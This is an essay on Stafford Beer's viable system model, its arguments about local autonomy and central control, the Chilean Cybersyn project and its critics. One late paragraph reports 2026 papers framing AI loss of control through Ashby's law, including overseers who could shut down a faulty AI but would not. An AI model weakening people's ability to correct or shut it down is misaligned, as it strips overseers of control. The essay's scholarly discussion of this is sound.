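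### Why the parts have to act on their own

Beer's argument for autonomy starts from the centre's shortage of variety. Suppose a chain has 20 shops, each of which may face any of 1,024 situations on a given day. Each shop then has a variety of 10 bits, and the chain has 200 if the shops are independent. A head office that can distinguish about a million situations has only 20 bits, so it has to discard the other 180, as it does when it reads a weekly total instead of each shop's diary.

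A difference left out of a report still exists in the shop. If a freezer breaks down, the food in it thaws whether or not the weekly total reflects it. Beer held that someone still has to absorb the variety the centre has discarded, and the people on the spot are best placed to do so. They therefore need the freedom to act without asking. Otherwise nobody deals with the freezer and the shop loses the food, which a head office might tolerate if it happened rarely.

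If the shops ignored one another, several might count on the same spare freezer. Beer therefore wanted the parts to act within a shared model of the whole, so each could judge how its actions would affect the others. A shop manager who knows that the chain depends on its reputation for fresh fish can throw out a doubtful batch without phoning anyone.

Beer's example was the body. The heart speeds up on the stairs without conscious instruction, and a person can ignore traffic until a horn sounds. The body combines local action with central attention, and a manager can do the same instead of running everything or nothing. But unlike a heart, a shop manager may gain from deception, for example by hiding losses to earn a bonus. Autonomy in a firm therefore needs checks that the comparison with the body leaves out.

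### How much should the centre decide?

Beer built this argument into his viable system model, which describes how a system must be organised to maintain an independent existence. Each viable system contains smaller ones and belongs to a larger one, as a factory belongs to a firm and the firm to an industry. Beer said that autonomy in the model "does not mean zero interference". Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes Beer's rule that the managing level should intervene only as much as is needed to hold the system together.

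Suppose two divisions of a firm buy steel from a supplier that can deliver 100 tonnes a week. Each division may order any whole number of tonnes from 0 to 70, so there are 71 × 71 = 5,041 possible pairs of orders. In 820 of them, the total exceeds 100. Head office could prevent this in several ways:

| Rule | Pairs of orders still open to the divisions |
|---|---|
| The two orders together must not exceed 100 tonnes | 4,221 |
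| Neither division may order more than 50 tonnes | 2,601 |
| Head office fixes both orders | 1 |

Under Beer's rule, the joint limit is better because it removes only the pairs that cause the trouble. The advantage of the 50-tonne limit is that the divisions can place their orders without consulting each other.

In another version of the rule, Beer said that the centre should set the pattern and leave the content to local managers. He applied it to salary scales, company cars and an order to cut all stocks by ten per cent. A common salary scale can belong to the pattern, because divisions that bid against each other for the same engineers raise costs for the whole firm. An engineer's place on the scale is content, and the local manager knows more about it. The firm's cohesion depends less obviously on which car a salesman drives.

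The stock cut dictates content. Suppose two depots each hold 100 bearings, and before the next delivery one will need 60 and the other 95. A uniform cut leaves each with 90, so the second runs out. If head office asked only for a total of 180, the managers could keep 80 at the first depot and 100 at the second, and both would have enough. But the uniform cut is quick and easy to check, and it may be the only one managers will accept if each insists that their own stocks are special.

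In a lecture in February 1973, Beer went further and called liberty "a computable function of effectiveness" for any system whose objectives are known. One can compute it in the steel example. If the objective is to stay within 100 tonnes, the divisions keep 4,221 of their 5,041 choices. If head office also wants the first division to order at least 60 tonnes, they keep 396. The calculation is simple once someone has chosen the objective, but the result depends mostly on that choice.

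### Bureaucracy and the variety of everyone

Beer described bureaucracy as a system that preserves itself. A licensing office, for example, may keep an obsolete form because its staff would have less to do without it. Officials follow the procedure because improvising exposes them to blame, so the office has few responses when something new happens.

But self-preservation cannot be the whole fault, because Beer's viable systems also maintain themselves. The objection must be that the office survives at the expense of its purpose, and people may disagree about what that purpose is. Beer wrote in 1989 that the biggest confusion of his career concerned the purpose of a health system, a question with as many answers as there were interests involved.

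Beer concluded that the variety needed to run society lies with everyone. A population can notice more problems and try more remedies than any ministry. But the same people cause many of the disturbances, and their responses can cancel out, as when every driver avoids a traffic jam by taking the same side street. To regulate anything together, they need ways to communicate and some agreement about which outcomes are acceptable.

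Beer proposed one such channel for Chile. Pickering's longer study, *The Cybernetic Brain*, describes a dial that television viewers could turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" during a politician's speech. The combined reading would appear on screen, so the politician could respond to it and the viewers could see the response. Beer preferred this to opinion polls because a poll covers only what the pollster thinks to ask.

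Beer's son Simon built a prototype with ten meters and tried it in Chile with fifteen friends. They soon learned to rig it and plotted to confuse the lecturer by alternating approval and disapproval. The government never introduced the system. A trial among friends is weak evidence of how a nation would use it, but a political party could organise the same trick in earnest. The combined reading also has the fault Beer found in a hospital's average temperature, because the needle may rest in the middle when half the viewers are delighted and half are furious.

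### Does Ashby's law favour freedom?

Coercion is also a form of attenuation. A curfew that everyone obeys leaves only one pattern of movement at night, just as a rule to be at work by nine leaves only one pattern of attendance. Coercion can also amplify, since one public arrest may keep thousands at home. In Ashby's table, a police state that reduces the number of disturbances is equivalent to a department store that puts up signs. A ruler can also dominate people without understanding them, as a jailer can hold prisoners without knowing what they are thinking.

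Beer's case against domination therefore depends on three things he adds to the law: a preference for liberty, a claim that heavy restriction destroys resilience, and an assumption that the goals are fine-grained.

*The Cybernetic Brain* notes that Beer took the value of freedom and democracy for granted and concentrated on how to arrange institutions to give people more of both. He held that people should restrict one another's variety as little as practicable. A ruler could reject this principle without misunderstanding Ashby's law. For example, all three rules for ordering steel keep the firm within its supply, and the law gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves the most choices open.

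In answering a complaint about free will, Beer separated the health of a system from the freedom of its members. He wrote in 1989 that people who find a system oppressive can leave, and that this makes no difference to the system unless they are hard to replace. The option of leaving helps an employee with other job offers much more than it helps a citizen whose government guards the border.

The claim about resilience is empirical. Suppose a new disease attacks the crops of ten villages, and each village, working independently, has a 20 per cent chance of finding a remedy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, and the others can then copy it. If a ministry instead makes every village use one treatment with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance of success is only 20 per cent. But the harm here comes from uniformity, which the ministry could avoid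 by ordering ten different trials. Local freedom can also make things worse, for example if one village refuses to burn its infected plants and the disease spreads from there.

Chile provides some evidence on the other side. During the truck strike of October 1972, as *The Cybernetic Brain* points out, the government used Beer's network to direct transport from the centre, without the negotiation between levels that his model called for. Beer was very pleased with the result. But the strike was a short emergency in which the aim was obvious. Central direction might still have weakened the economy's ability to adapt if it had lasted for years.

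The assumption about goals matters most. Suppose 1,000 households each need one of eight kinds of help. A ministry that wants every household to get the right kind has to choose among eight responses for each, which takes 3 bits per household, or 3,000 bits in all. It will probably do better to let people choose for themselves. A ministry that only wants to report that every household has received a parcel can send them all the same one. Similarly, a ruler who wants quiet streets and a fixed quantity of grain can ignore almost everything else about the population.

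Beer's argument is therefore strongest when applied to a government that wants people to do well in their own different ways, because no central office can know enough to arrange that by command. It is weakest against a tyrant, whose aims may be simple enough to achieve by crude methods.

### Who chooses the goals?

Critics of the Chilean project focused on this point. In February 1973, Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that Beer had produced a tool that "vastly increases the power at the top". Beer replied to another critic that he would rather use computers to serve the people than to "calculate over-kill" or spy on citizens' credit.

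Thomas collects several of the later attacks. John Adams, reviewing Beer's lecture on liberty in 1973, called the model a computerised tyranny that works the same way for a worker and a minister as for a slave and a master. Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller. Peter Checkland feared that units Beer called autonomous would have only as much freedom as the system's cohesion allowed.

The philosopher Werner Ulrich gave the most detailed criticism in 1981. He described Beer's ideal as "intrinsic control, but extrinsic motivation", meaning that the system regulates itself but its purposes come from outside. He thought the purpose of the Chilean system was efficient production. It might help workers produce more, but it did not help them decide what to produce or why. Ulrich accepted that the government's overall aim was democratic socialism, but he thought the tool was closer to "managerial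 fascism".

Adams objected that anyone in power could use the tools, while Ulrich objected that they gave people no way to choose their own ends. Ulrich also objected to the automatic alarms. If a factory's figures stayed abnormal beyond an agreed time, the system alerted the level above. Beer thought of this alert as a cry for help, but a hostile ministry could use it to decide which factory to close. Ulrich argued that human managers could learn which problems to pass on, and so protect the people below them. But managers could also hide problems that the workers wanted the ministry to know about, which is a reason to keep some alarms automatic.

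Beer published a reply to Ulrich in 1983. In his 1989 paper, he referred readers to his 1983 discussions and retold a story about explaining the model to Allende. Its highest function, System Five, gives the whole system its identity. Beer had thought of this as the president, but Allende told him it was the people. Beer added that the presidency might embody the people, or that "a gang of thugs" might take it over, as happened in 1973. He held that his model makes such problems explicit rather than creating them.

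That is a reasonable defence of a model, but anyone who makes it accepts much of what Adams had said. Nothing in the diagram prevents a junta, rather than a parliament, from occupying System Five.

*The Cybernetic Brain* gives a better answer to the charge that the model simply passes orders down. The model's levels are supposed to adjust to each other, and each can reject the other's proposals until they find one both accept. Critics mostly overlooked this. But the book also concedes that whoever was in charge could easily switch off this mutual adjustment, and that nobody had asked the Chilean workers what arrangement they wanted.

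Thomas defends Beer by arguing that his critics did not distinguish between different meanings of "freedom". He also applies a test from the philosopher Karl Popper and finds that Allende's leadership was not hostile to democracy. That finding bears on whether Beer should have worked for Allende, but the tools could have outlasted the government.

Two papers from 2026 apply related ideas to AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so their definition includes the choice of goals that Ulrich found missing in Beer. When they apply Ashby's law, they consider both how much power a system has to intervene and whether its decision-making will use that power. For example, engineers who could shut down a faulty AI system but would never do so have less control than their authority suggests.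 This distinction is their addition, as is their conclusion that people can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) include the viable system model in their discussion of how to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Beer made the case for local autonomy within that model, and Fletcher and Khan use it in thinking about AI.

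### Beer's own warnings

At the end of July 1973, Beer received messages from Allende's opponents. According to his account, which *The Cybernetic Brain* quotes, they considered Cybersyn the best project of Allende's government and intended to continue it without the "nonsense" of worker participation. Beer found the messages obnoxious. The episode supports Adams's charge, because people who rejected Beer's politics still expected to find his tools useful, although they never had to make them work.

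Beer acknowledged in his Massey Lectures that a model of the public could be turned against the public, and he warned of an "electronic mafia". For instance, a model that helps a publisher find the right book for each reader could also help a government choose which threat to use on each citizen. He proposed democratic control over science as the remedy.

This remedy must also satisfy Ashby's law. Suppose officials search a database of citizens 10,000 times a month, and 20 of the searches are improper. An elected committee that checks 100 searches at random has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one improper search. If it checks 1,000, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. The committee therefore needs enough staff to check the searches, as well as the power to punish the officials responsible, and it could lose both under a government willing to close a parliament.
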